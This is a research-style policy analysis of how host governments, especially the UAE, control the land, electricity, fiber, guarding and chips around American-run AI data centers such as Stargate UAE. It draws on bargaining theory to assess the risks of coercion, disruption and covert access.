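# Host control of land, power, network and perimeter around American-run AI data centers abroad

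## What the host controls when an American company runs the servers

American companies run many data centers in other countries, where the operator and the host share control of the site. The operator is the company that administers the servers and decides what runs on them. The host is the state where the site stands, along with the companies that state owns or directs. Even when an American operator has sole charge of every machine, the host may own the land, sell the electricity, carry the data traffic and police the road to the gate.

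Companies build abroad partly because some services have to run close to their users, and partly because they need electricity sooner than the American grid can supply it. In late 2024 the AI newsletter Transformer reported that a "power crunch" at home was pushing AI companies toward the Gulf states, which build power plants quickly and have money to invest. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a study of what drives these investments, ranks how quickly a site can get power above energy prices and tax breaks. American policy is unsettled. President Trump announced agreements for large AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, but on November 20, 2026 he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers overseas, without saying which companies would pay it (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building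 data centers overseas*).

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the scale. It catalogued 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these included many of the largest and accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent.

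The 48 percent figure could be too high or too low. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment, and American firms account for about three quarters of the rest. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services, so they included firms such as Equinix that mostly rent space and power to customers with their own servers. They also searched country by country for "sovereign compute projects", a phrase that probably favors state-backed schemes over ordinary commercial sites. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements.

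A government can regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, so Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's computing capacity American law might reach. They combined their figure with an outside estimate that 54 percent of that capacity is in the United States, and concluded that Washington might claim jurisdiction over about 76 percent. This implies that American companies hold roughly 22 percent of the world's capacity on other states' territory.

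### The layers of a campus

A campus is the whole site, including its land, buildings, substations, cooling plant, roads and fences. Control passes from the host to the operator somewhere between the public road and the server. The exact point depends on the deal, but the usual pattern is fairly clear.

The outermost layer of host control is legal. Operators buy land in some countries and lease it in others, sometimes from a state body, but in either case the host government grants the permits and can withdraw them. Richardson and colleagues found reports of setbacks at 12 percent of the projects they catalogued. The most common causes were politics or regulation in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled staff or chips.

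The outer perimeter consists of the fence, gates, roads and airspace around the campus. A company that builds for itself usually secures its own fence. Google Cloud lists vehicle barriers, cameras and laser-based intrusion detection among the protections at data centers that Google designs and builds. On a site that a local partner developed, the partner's guards are more likely to staff the gate. In both cases the operator's authority ends at the property line. The host controls the roads, airspace and police beyond it, as well as customs clearance for spare parts and visas for visiting engineers.

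Electricity reaches the site through a substation, where transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. The supplier is usually a state company or a regulated monopoly, and the largest sites can't replace it at short notice. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the full power demand of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes Stargate UAE, at a quarter of current demand. The UAE has been revising the plan since the Iran war, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). An operator can build its own gas plant on the campus, but it then depends on a pipeline instead of a transmission line. A host may not fully control its own grid, either. Rice University's Baker Institute (2025) warned that entities linked to China are in a position to influence power grids and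 147 power plants across Southeast Asia.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so cooling matters almost as much as power. Racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each when filled with AI chips, and above 100 kilowatts they need liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. That liquid circulates in a closed loop and needs little topping up, but the site may also use outside water to get rid of the heat. Evaporating water uses less electricity than running fans and chillers but requires a steady water supply. The host's control over cooling water therefore depends partly on the site's design. At Farciennes in Belgium, Google won a permit in 2024 for three air-cooled buildings, then applied to merge two of them into a larger one cooled with water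 from the River Sambre, as Lutz (2026) recounted in *Google paused data centers in Belgium and Virginia in the same week*. The change would have given the Belgian authorities control over cooling water that they did not have under the first design.

Large American companies own or lease a good deal of the fiber-optic cable that carries data, but inside a foreign country the cable crosses land that the host regulates, and the host's telecom regulator decides who may carry traffic. In many places, only a few national carriers may do so. Because operators encrypt what they send, a carrier can cut or slow the traffic much more easily than it can read it.

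Ownership of the building shell varies most. At the end of 2025 the hyperscale companies, meaning the largest cloud and internet firms, had almost 60 percent of their capacity in buildings they had built and owned, and leased the rest, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* puts about a third of the live capacity of ten leading companies, and around 40 percent of Microsoft's, in colocation sites, where a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling. Both sets of figures cover the companies' whole portfolios and do not separate out sites abroad. Ownership matters because a landlord's staff typically run the generators and chillers and hold the keys to the rooms next to the servers, and abroad the landlord may be a company that the host owns.

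In most arrangements, the area the operator controls begins at the inner perimeter, the locked and monitored boundary around the data hall (the room that holds the servers) or around a group of racks. When Google places servers in other companies' buildings, it adds its own physical controls, including independent biometric checks, according to SecurityWeek. Inside the perimeter, the operator normally owns or leases the servers, and its staff or contractors replace failed parts.

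The innermost layer is the administrator accounts, which let their holders install software, read storage and shut machines down. An operator can use these accounts from the United States, over fiber that the host's carriers may control. If that fiber stops working and the operator has no other link, it can no longer monitor the machines. Remote access also means that a thief with a stolen password may never need to enter the site.

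### Training, inference and model weights

The work a data center does determines what its host could take or spoil. An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it again. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single ordinary drive.

Training sets a model's weights. Thousands of chips work on one job for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results with each other but very little with the outside world. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Requests and answers travel over the network, so an inference site needs its outside connection all the time. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that delay matters for inference, which favors sites near users,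 while training is far less tied to a place.

A cut network cable stops an inference site at once but can leave a training run going, at least until someone outside needs to intervene. A power failure that outlasts the batteries and generators stops both kinds of work. The company training a model loses the work done since the last saved copy, and can resume elsewhere only if it has another cluster of similar size free. An inference provider can send its users to other sites if those have room.

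For secrecy, training and inference sites differ less than they seem to. An inference site has to hold a full copy of every model it serves, so a company that trains only in the United States may still have its weights in a dozen other countries. The two kinds of work are also hard to separate cleanly, because developers run inference for their own research, which Brookings groups with training as especially sensitive. The balance between them is uncertain too, since Brookings cites an International Energy Agency report that describes a decisive shift of energy use toward inference and an earlier report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear.

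### Coercion, disruption and covert access

Coercion means using the threat of harm to obtain a concession. A host might hint at trouble with the power supply unless the operator drops a particular customer or Washington approves an arms sale. The host can do this without entering the building, but it must control something the operator cannot quickly replace, and the other side must believe the threat. The grid connection is the obvious source of leverage. Permits could also provide it, as could fiber at an inference site and water where the cooling depends on it.

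Disruption means stopping or degrading the site's work, with or without a demand. It relies on the same outer layers, but here the host has to act and bear the consequences, including lost electricity sales and alarmed investors elsewhere in the economy. Speed also matters more, because withdrawing a permit may take months to affect a running site, while opening a circuit breaker takes a moment. Brookings names cooling systems, transformers and generators as components whose loss can take a large cluster offline. A host that wanted to avoid blame could let one of them fail or let a fuel delivery arrive late.

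Covert access means reaching equipment or signals without the operator's knowledge. It requires physical proximity, so controlling the main switch at the substation helps the host little. The host could tap the fiber route, or plant devices in the building shell during construction. To copy weights directly, it would need a way through the inner perimeter, a recruited employee or an administrator's credentials. Control of the outer layers helps indirectly, since whoever runs the gate has a say in which contractors come in. Konstantin Pilz, then a researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told Transformer that the American government would have more limited intelligence capabilities abroad for investigating and preventing theft. He was referring to theft by China, and states other than the host might also want access.

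These aims can conflict. A threat works only if the other side knows about it, while a host that is secretly copying data has reason to keep the power on. All three differ from legal seizure, in which the host openly takes ownership of the assets through its courts or by decree.

### The missing case

Searches of public reporting up to early December 2026 found no case of a host cutting, or threatening to cut, power or access at an American-run AI campus to gain leverage. The closest events concern building sites. On November 26, 2026, inspectors from Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, entered Google's site at Farciennes and ordered about 300 construction workers to stop. Wallonia's planning minister had overturned the amended permit in August, citing water demand and the risk of drought. Google appealed and kept building until, Lutz reports, Greenpeace Belgium filed a complaint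 backed by satellite images. Google says its original permit is still valid, and a court will hear the case in the new year.

Finland had done something similar in October, when its licensing authority told the company responsible for two planned Google sites to stop felling trees and moving earth until the environmental assessments were complete, according to Xinhua's *Finnish authority halts work at Google data center sites over environmental assessment* (2026). An estimated 250,000 trees had already been cut down, according to Hong's *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (2026).

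Both governments were enforcing planning law, not coercing Google. On the public record, they wanted only compliance, and no running server lost power. The Belgian case still shows that a friendly host can send officials to an American company's site and stop work the same day. It also shows that "the host" is not always a single actor. The European Commission proposed a law in June that aims to at least triple the EU's data center capacity, and five months later a regional government inside the EU halted work at one of the sites. Treating the host as a single actor is more accurate where one government owns the utility, the carrier and the landlord.

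The lack of a known case is weak evidence that hosts cannot or will not use these layers. AI campuses on this scale are new, and a government still courting investors has good reason to behave well. A minister's quiet warning to an executive might never reach the press, and successful covert access would, by definition, escape the operator's notice.

Judging what hosts could do requires several kinds of indirect evidence, because each covers only part of the problem. Bargaining theory and the history of American bases and embassies abroad help explain how governments behave when they control something another state needs, but none of those sites was a data center. Engineering records and laboratory experiments cover the relevant machines but not the politics. The 2026 war in the Gulf damaged working data centers, though the attacker was a hostile neighbor, not the host. Contracts are the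 natural place to begin because they determine which layers (land, power, network and perimeter) a particular host controls.

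## What the Abu Dhabi agreements and utility contracts show

Public information about the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi comes mostly from press statements, an American export rule and the utilities' announcements about their contracts. Several parties with different interests describe the same division of roles, so that account is fairly reliable. The press statements omit the clauses that determine what each party may do if relations break down.

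### Builder, landlord and operator

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus on May 15, 2025. The plan is for 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 will build the campus, which will be "operated in partnership with several US companies". The computing capacity is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further in the same document, saying that "American companies will operate the data centers".

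Those two descriptions of who operates the site could mean quite different arrangements. Under a partnership, G42's staff might keep running the generators and chillers after the servers arrive, whereas Lutnick's wording suggests that an American company takes over the whole building. The statement does not specify which arrangement applies or which government approves the other cloud providers.

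A week later the companies involved announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that forms the first part of the campus. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), published on the Emirati president's website, G42 will build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, Nvidia will supply the chips, and Cisco will provide the networking and security products. The announcement does not specify how the two operators will divide the work. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described the project as pairing Oracle's cloud with "nation-scale sovereign infrastructure", which suggests that Oracle will administer the servers and OpenAI will be the main user. Ellison also expected every Emirati government agency to be able to connect its data to the AI models there. The host would then be a customer of the site as well as its landlord, and a power cut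 would interrupt its own services.

Although G42 is a company, for most purposes it belongs on the host's side. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that it is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Data Center Dynamics' *UAE telco e& to sell its stake in Khazna Data Centers* adds that he chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund for AI, and the Commerce statement quotes him as chairman of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. A dispute between an American operator and its landlord could therefore reach the national security adviser through the company's own management.

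Americans own part of G42. The private equity firm Silver Lake is a minority shareholder, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*, and Microsoft has also invested. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign investment firm, bought a minority stake in 2020. An American minority investor may hear of trouble early and object to it, but would not normally have the power to decide who guards a site.

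The developer of Stargate UAE is Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary that builds large data centers and rents them out. S&P Global (2025) reports that Khazna began in 2012 with money from Mubadala, which owned the land under its buildings and a majority of the company. By 2022, G42 and the telecom group e& together owned all of it. In 2025, e& sold its 40 percent stake for $2.2 billion. According to Khazna Data Centers' *Khazna welcomes MGX and Silver Lake as strategic minority investors* (2025), G42 holds the majority after the sale, and MGX and Silver Lake hold smaller stakes.

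The early Khazna sites show that the landowner and the company renting out the building can be different, even when both are Emirati. For the new campus, neither the Commerce statement nor the Stargate launch announcement names the landowner or describes a lease. IEEE ComSoc reports that G42 is paying for the buildings, so G42 or Khazna probably owns the shells. A long lease with a right to stay during disputes would protect the American companies occupying them better than a service contract that the landlord could suspend.

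### Who owns the chips

At Stargate UAE, the host's side may own the servers as well as the buildings. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, lists G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

The export approvals are consistent with Stargate UAE's chips having more than one owner. In October 2025 the American government approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers with projects in the UAE, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The following month G42 won approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At roughly 140 kilowatts per rack of 72 chips, 35,000 would need about 70 megawatts, around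 a third of the 200 megawatts in Stargate UAE's first phase. Unless G42 has received more chips since then, someone else would have to own the rest. Epoch AI also leaves this possibility open, writing that "G42 and/or Oracle" can apparently acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year.

If Oracle's engineers hold the administrator accounts, G42 could own a rack and still be unable to read what runs on it. But ownership would help the host in other ways. A company that owns a failed server has an obvious claim to get it back, along with any storage drives inside, unless the contract provides for destroying them. It also has a better legal argument for keeping the machines if the American tenant leaves. In a seizure, the host would not need to expropriate equipment that one of its own companies already owned.

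This matters because the sums are large. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt.

### Electricity from the power plant to the fence

The Commerce statement lists nuclear, solar and gas power as the campus's energy sources. The utilities' announcements are more useful because they show which organization controls each step.

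The central company is Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC). A joint announcement with Abu Dhabi National Energy Company (TAQA) in December 2025 describes EWEC as the emirate's "sole procurer and supplier" of water and electricity. At the time, EWEC was part of ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state holding company. EWEC plans how much generation Abu Dhabi needs, buys the plants' output and decides from hour to hour which plants run and at what level (dispatch). Because EWEC is also the only bulk supplier of water, the campus would depend on it for any outside water used for cooling, though Epoch AI lists the cooling method as unknown.

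TAQA, a locally listed company controlled by the Abu Dhabi state, is building Al Dhafra, a 1-gigawatt gas plant, to supply data center projects. TAQA fully owns the project company and the company that will run and maintain the plant. In April 2025, TAQA signed a 24-year power purchase agreement to sell the plant's output to EWEC. The plant costs 3.6 billion dirhams (about $980 million), and debt funds roughly 85 percent of that.

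Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, is building the other dedicated source. The project combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of battery storage, according to *Masdar secures funding for $6.1bn 'round-the-clock' clean energy project* (Nagraj, 2026). It is meant to deliver up to 1 gigawatt day and night. Full batteries could supply that for 19 hours without sun, ignoring losses. The project had raised $5 billion from 13 banks by July 2026. TAQA owns 43 percent of Masdar's renewables business, so the two sources are less independent than their technologies suggest.

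Neither plant was due to be running when the first campus buildings were finished. The energy newsletter MEES reported in January 2026 that both were due online in 2027, and Rahman's *Taqa and Ewec complete $980 million Al Dhafra power plant deal* gives the same year for the Masdar project. Unless one of them has started early, the first data halls will draw on Abu Dhabi's existing power stations, which include the nuclear plant at Barakah.

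In the last known step, TAQA's subsidiary TAQA Transmission will build the grid links that connect the new generation to the new demand. These links are probably the most important part of the chain for anyone worried about deliberate disruption. On a shared grid, electricity from Al Dhafra mixes with power from other plants. Shutting Al Dhafra would reduce supply to the whole system, and EWEC could make up the loss from other stations if it had spare capacity. To cut off only the campus, the host would need the transmission company, or whoever runs the substation, to open breakers on the lines or at the substation that feed it.

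The 24-year PPA offers the Americans little protection against this. It is a contract between two Emirati companies, and it assures TAQA of revenue and EWEC of supply. An American operator's rights would come from a separate contract for electricity delivered to the campus, or from promises in its lease with Khazna. The TAQA and EWEC announcement doesn't mention such a contract, priority in a shortage, compensation for a power cut or ownership of the campus substation. If Khazna buys the electricity and passes it on, OpenAI and Oracle may have no direct contract with the utility.

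Agricultural Bank of China and ICBC, both controlled by the Chinese state, are among the 14 banks named as lenders to Al Dhafra, alongside HSBC and Standard Chartered. Lenders to a power plant normally see technical and financial reports and acquire rights if the borrower defaults, but they do not operate the plant. American rules that keep Chinese companies away from the chips evidently did not stop Chinese banks from financing the project that will help power those chips.

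*Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that all the UAE's data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly 2 percent of a national total of 173. Running continuously at five gigawatts, the campus would use almost 44 terawatt-hours a year, about a quarter of that total, in line with Zanon.

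Wood Mackenzie does not appear to expect Stargate UAE to be running at full load by 2030. It forecasts that all Emirati data centers will use just over 6 terawatt-hours that year, while Stargate UAE alone would use almost 9 at full load. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will be running around the start of 2028. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless the cluster sits partly idle. Hundt and colleagues acknowledge that faster growth could require more gas turbines. The difference affects how exposed the utilities are, because if they build for a customer that arrives late, Abu Dhabi has to find other uses for a good deal of new capacity.

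### Fiber and guards

The documents contain much less about the network. When e& sold its shares in Khazna, the two companies said that e& would remain a partner and supply "AI-grade connectivity". That statement is about Khazna's business in general. It makes e& the leading candidate to carry the campus's traffic but does not prove that e& will do so. Cisco's equipment will direct traffic inside the cluster and help secure it, but the campus also needs a provider for the cables that leave the site.

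The UAE has two national carriers, e& (formerly Etisalat) and du. The federal government owns a majority of e& through its sovereign fund, the Emirates Investment Authority, which is also the largest shareholder in du. A second carrier therefore protects an operator against a broken cable or a technical fault much better than against a government order. Many of the submarine cables that serve the country come ashore at carrier-run landing stations around Fujairah on the east coast, and data from Abu Dhabi has to cross the country overland to reach them. The Commerce statement and the launch announcement do not name the routes or landing stations the campus will use, or indicate whether the Americans will have their own fiber or satellite links.

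The carriers formally answer to the federal government through the Emirates Investment Authority, while the utilities EWEC and TAQA belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Mohamed heads both governments, so there is little reason to expect a split like the one over Google's site in Belgium.

Guarding is the least documented layer. Neither the Commerce statement nor the launch announcement identifies who will guard the outer perimeter. The Critical Infrastructure and Coastal Protection Authority, a military body, has guarded Abu Dhabi's oil installations and the Barakah nuclear plant, so it or a successor would be a natural choice for a national project. The plan also includes a science park on the campus, which, if built, would give people with no business in the data centers a reason to pass through the outer gate.

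Neither document puts Americans in charge of the inner perimeter. "Operated by OpenAI and Oracle" might well cover the locks, cameras and visitor lists of the data halls, but it could also mean only the machines. The answer is most likely to be in the conditions on the export licenses, but the Commerce Department did not list the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it attached to G42's November 2025 approval. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that some Emirati companies have built compliance programs to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. Those requirements could plausibly include rules about who may enter a data hall, but it is unclear whether they require American guards or only guards who meet an American standard.

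US Customs and Border Protection officers inspect travelers and enforce American law at a preclearance facility in Abu Dhabi, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. This precedent shows that the UAE does not object in principle to an American-controlled space behind an Emirati perimeter.

American officials have talked more about inspecting the data centers than about guarding them. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, argued in July 2025 that chip smuggling would be easy to detect because the racks are about 2.4 meters tall and the servers weigh 1,600 kilograms. An inspector could visit a data center and "count the racks", he said (The National, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, already has at least one export control officer in the UAE. Counting racks would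 probably show whether one had been removed, but it would not detect a device on a fiber line or the copying of a model's weights.

G42 is also testing a monitoring system it calls the Common Operating Picture. According to the embassy, it uses cryptography to track each job on a cluster and gives American partners a live view of who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed it as a voluntary measure. The system is aimed at unauthorized customers, and a company on the host's side is building it. How well it would work as a check on G42 itself depends on whether Americans can verify the records independently. Helberg referred to clusters "used and owned by G42", which supports the view that G42 owns some of the American chips in the country, though he did not mention Stargate UAE.

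### The terms that bind the host

In exchange for the chips, the UAE accepted obligations on investment and security. The Emirati side agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). For a full 5-gigawatt campus, that would mean at least 5 gigawatts in America. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a smaller version of this arrangement, in which Emirati money goes into the company's American Stargate sites. The UAE reaffirmed the commitment in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The published summaries give no timetable or penalty for falling behind.

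The security terms mainly concern China, though the Commerce statement never mentions the country. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations with American ones and to prevent diversion, meaning the transfer of chips to people or places the license does not cover. The two governments will also tighten the checks on who may rent computing power. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that China is the UAE's largest trading partner and that the Biden administration had limited Emirati access to American chips because of the UAE's ties to China. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, has since declared that his country is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging, but the summaries of the agreement do not specify which Chinese AI partnerships the UAE must end.

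Chip licenses gave Washington its most direct control, since a host that broke its promises could find the next shipment refused. A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 loosened that control. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without applying for a license each time:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
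- Certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries in the UAE.
- Two AI companies based in the UAE, which must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027 or apply again to keep their status.

Other buyers in the UAE still need a license. BIS intends to favorably review applications for MGX, the fund that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. The exemption does not override separate American rules on forbidden uses and users.

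The requirement to become American is odd, and Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define it. It might mean incorporating in the United States, moving the headquarters there or selling a majority of the shares to Americans, and each would affect control of the company very differently. If a firm with a role at the campus made such a change, some of the buildings or chips there could become American property on paper, but the grid connection, roads and police would stay under local control.

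The July rule reduces how often an American official must approve a shipment, and this also applies to shipments for the host government. Washington can still reverse the rule. Export rules of this kind are exempt from the usual notice and comment period, so BIS could impose a stricter rule as quickly as it introduced this one. But a new rule would not retrieve chips already installed, and whether the threat of one would restrain a host depends on how many more chips that host needs.

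The two Commerce statements and the explanatory text of the July rule deal with where chips go and who uses them. None of the three contains an Emirati promise to keep the electricity on, leave the fiber alone or let American engineers reach the site. The commercial contracts may contain such promises, but a company would have to enforce them against a landlord and a utility that answer to the same ruling family.

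### The state of construction in December 2026

Contractors began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of satellite images. In October, G42 (2025) announced that Khazna had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times and had received the first mechanical systems. Satellite images from November showed both buildings partly built. Work continued through the 2026 war with Iran after the companies took steps to protect their workers, according to people who spoke to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026).

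On December 8, 2026, news outlets reported that the two buildings were complete. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) gives their combined capacity as 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the facility is entering commissioning, in which engineers test the power, cooling and control systems before normal service. Crews are also preparing for the next phase.

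A finished building needs more work before it can operate as an AI cluster. Epoch AI had projected that both buildings would be operating by December 1, which now looks slightly early. The embassy's claim that the first 500 megawatts would come online in 2026 looks wrong, unless it includes capacity at other sites. According to the ambassador, the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, but he did not say which data center received them. A plan to disperse the campus after the Iranian attacks may change where the remaining 4.8 gigawatts are located.

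This timing matters for judging the host's behavior because, until commissioning ends, Stargate UAE has little or no AI work that anyone could interrupt. But the host's companies have had almost complete physical control of the site during the year and a half they spent pouring the concrete and laying the cables. Hiding a device in the structure would have been far easier in that period than after the operator moves in.

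### Microsoft's buildings and a Saudi project

Microsoft's presence in the UAE looks similar from the outside. Its $15.2 billion commitment includes a 200-megawatt expansion that Khazna will deliver, according to Hundt and colleagues. The first phase of Stargate UAE is the same size and has the same landlord. Microsoft has one publicly known protection, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement behind its 2024 partnership with G42. The embassy describes the agreement as a set of binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, which the companies developed with both governments. The description does not mention power supply or site access.

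Other American cloud deals combine layers that Stargate UAE may keep separate. Microsoft is working with du on a $544 million hyperscale data center, and Amazon Web Services has a $1 billion cloud expansion with e&. In such deals, a state-controlled carrier could provide both the building and the outside connection, so a single commercial dispute could affect both.

In Saudi Arabia, the American company may have even less control. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, started in May 2025 and plans a series of large data centers. It received the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300 chips. *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI is to be the first customer for a Humain site of about 500 megawatts, though it comes from Particle.news, a news aggregator and so a weak source. "Customer" may mean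 that xAI rents machines that Humain owns and runs, in which case the host would also control the administrator accounts. It could equally mean that xAI rents a hall and fills it with its own servers.

Humain's overall target is uncertain. Hundt and colleagues put it at around 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, while Al-Eqtisadiah reports plans for more than 6 gigawatts. Hundt and colleagues also find that the power market across the region still relies mainly on long-term sales to a single government-owned buyer. An operator that moved from Abu Dhabi to Riyadh would therefore probably depend on another state utility with no competitor.

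### The layers at the Abu Dhabi campus

"Not stated" in the table means the information appears in neither the May 2025 Commerce statement nor the Stargate UAE launch announcement. It may be in contracts or license conditions.

| Layer | Holder | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Not stated; Mubadala owned the land under Khazna's early sites | S&P Global |
| Buildings | Khazna, with G42 as majority owner, develops them; lease terms not stated | G42; Khazna Data Centers |
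| Buying and dispatch of electricity | EWEC | TAQA |
| Al Dhafra gas plant, 1 GW | TAQA; due in 2027 | TAQA; MEES |
| Solar and battery project, up to 1 GW | Masdar; due in 2027 | MEES; Nagraj |
| Grid links | TAQA Transmission | TAQA |
| Campus substation, backup generators and supply contract | Not stated | None |
| Cooling water | EWEC is the emirate's sole supplier; cooling method unknown | TAQA; Epoch AI |
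| Outside fiber | Not stated; e& is Khazna's connectivity partner | Khazna Data Centers |
| Outer perimeter | Not stated | None |
| Inner perimeter | Not stated; export approvals carry unlisted security conditions | US Department of Commerce |
| Chips | Probably G42; Oracle may own some | Epoch AI; Bloomberg |
| Operation of the cluster | OpenAI and Oracle; division of work not stated | mohamedbinzayed.ae |

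## When control of a site gives bargaining power

No published document obliges Abu Dhabi to keep the campus supplied with electricity, so the American companies there depend largely on the host having good reasons not to interfere. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of dependence for decades, first in copper mines and factories and later in banking networks. Their theories help explain when a host's physical control gives it bargaining power, although they were not written about AI data centers.

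### Fixed capital and the obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a scholar of multinational companies, introduced the "obsolescing bargain" in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Before a company invests, it can choose among several countries, and governments offer it incentives to come. Once it has built a mine or smelter, it can't move it. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe the company's assets as becoming hostages. The host can then take more, through measures ranging from higher taxes to expropriation, and is more likely to do so if the project earns much more than either side expected.

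The theory fits the nationalizations of the early 1970s fairly well. When Chile nationalized two American copper companies, Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing.

Outside mining and oil, the theory has a weaker record. In a 1987 study of manufacturers, Stephen Kobrin measured bargaining success by the share of a subsidiary that the foreign parent owned. He found that bargains tended not to obsolesce, especially in high-technology industries. In Mexico, foreign carmakers gained bargaining power after they arrived, as they formed close ties with local suppliers and customers. Eden and colleagues conclude that a company can maintain its position if it keeps supplying new technology that the host wants.

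A data center has features of both a mine and a factory. The buildings and substation can't move, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that a government finds it easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into its territory. But companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, and AI models need frequent updates to stay competitive. Abu Dhabi will need new American technology long after the buildings are finished, which should give it a weaker hold over an AI company than Chile had over Anaconda. Kobrin's evidence is limited here because ownership shares reflect slow changes in formal terms and would not show a ten-day power cut or a delayed permit.

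### The hold-up problem

Economists who study contracts call a more precise version of this idea the hold-up problem. It arises when one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside a particular relationship, and the other party uses that fact to demand better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press as an example.

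The owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs the owner $1,500 a day, and it would be worth $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere. The remaining $3,000 is the "quasi-rent". The owner needs this money to recover the cost of the press, but would keep the press where it is even without the money. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use the press on the same site, the first can force the price down by almost $2,000 before the owner does better by switching. If there is no second publisher, the whole $3,000 is at risk.

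The press owner can also demand more money from the publisher, who will lose money immediately if the newspaper can't find another press that night. The owner might justify the demand by inventing a breakdown or unusually high maintenance costs, which would be hard to disprove in court. Klein and colleagues add that a threat to remove the press can be credible even when it is illegal, because the publisher would lose money before a court could rule.

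If Epoch AI is right that G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, OpenAI could bargain with G42 by threatening to leave, because the limits on who may use the campus leave G42 few replacement tenants. That threat matters little while computing power is scarce. One Wall Street analyst told Carnegie Endowment that anyone with electricity for AI chips will find demand, "whatever the power costs". The shortage also gives G42 bargaining power over OpenAI, because a tenant that lost a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would struggle to rent another one.

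Klein and colleagues' reasoning about rented land suggests that some of the host's layers of control matter much more than others. Companies often put up buildings on leased land. This is fairly safe because the landowner can't take the land back while a court hears a dispute. It is no longer safe if the landowner also controls "the electricity supply to a building", and in that case the economists expect one party to own both assets.

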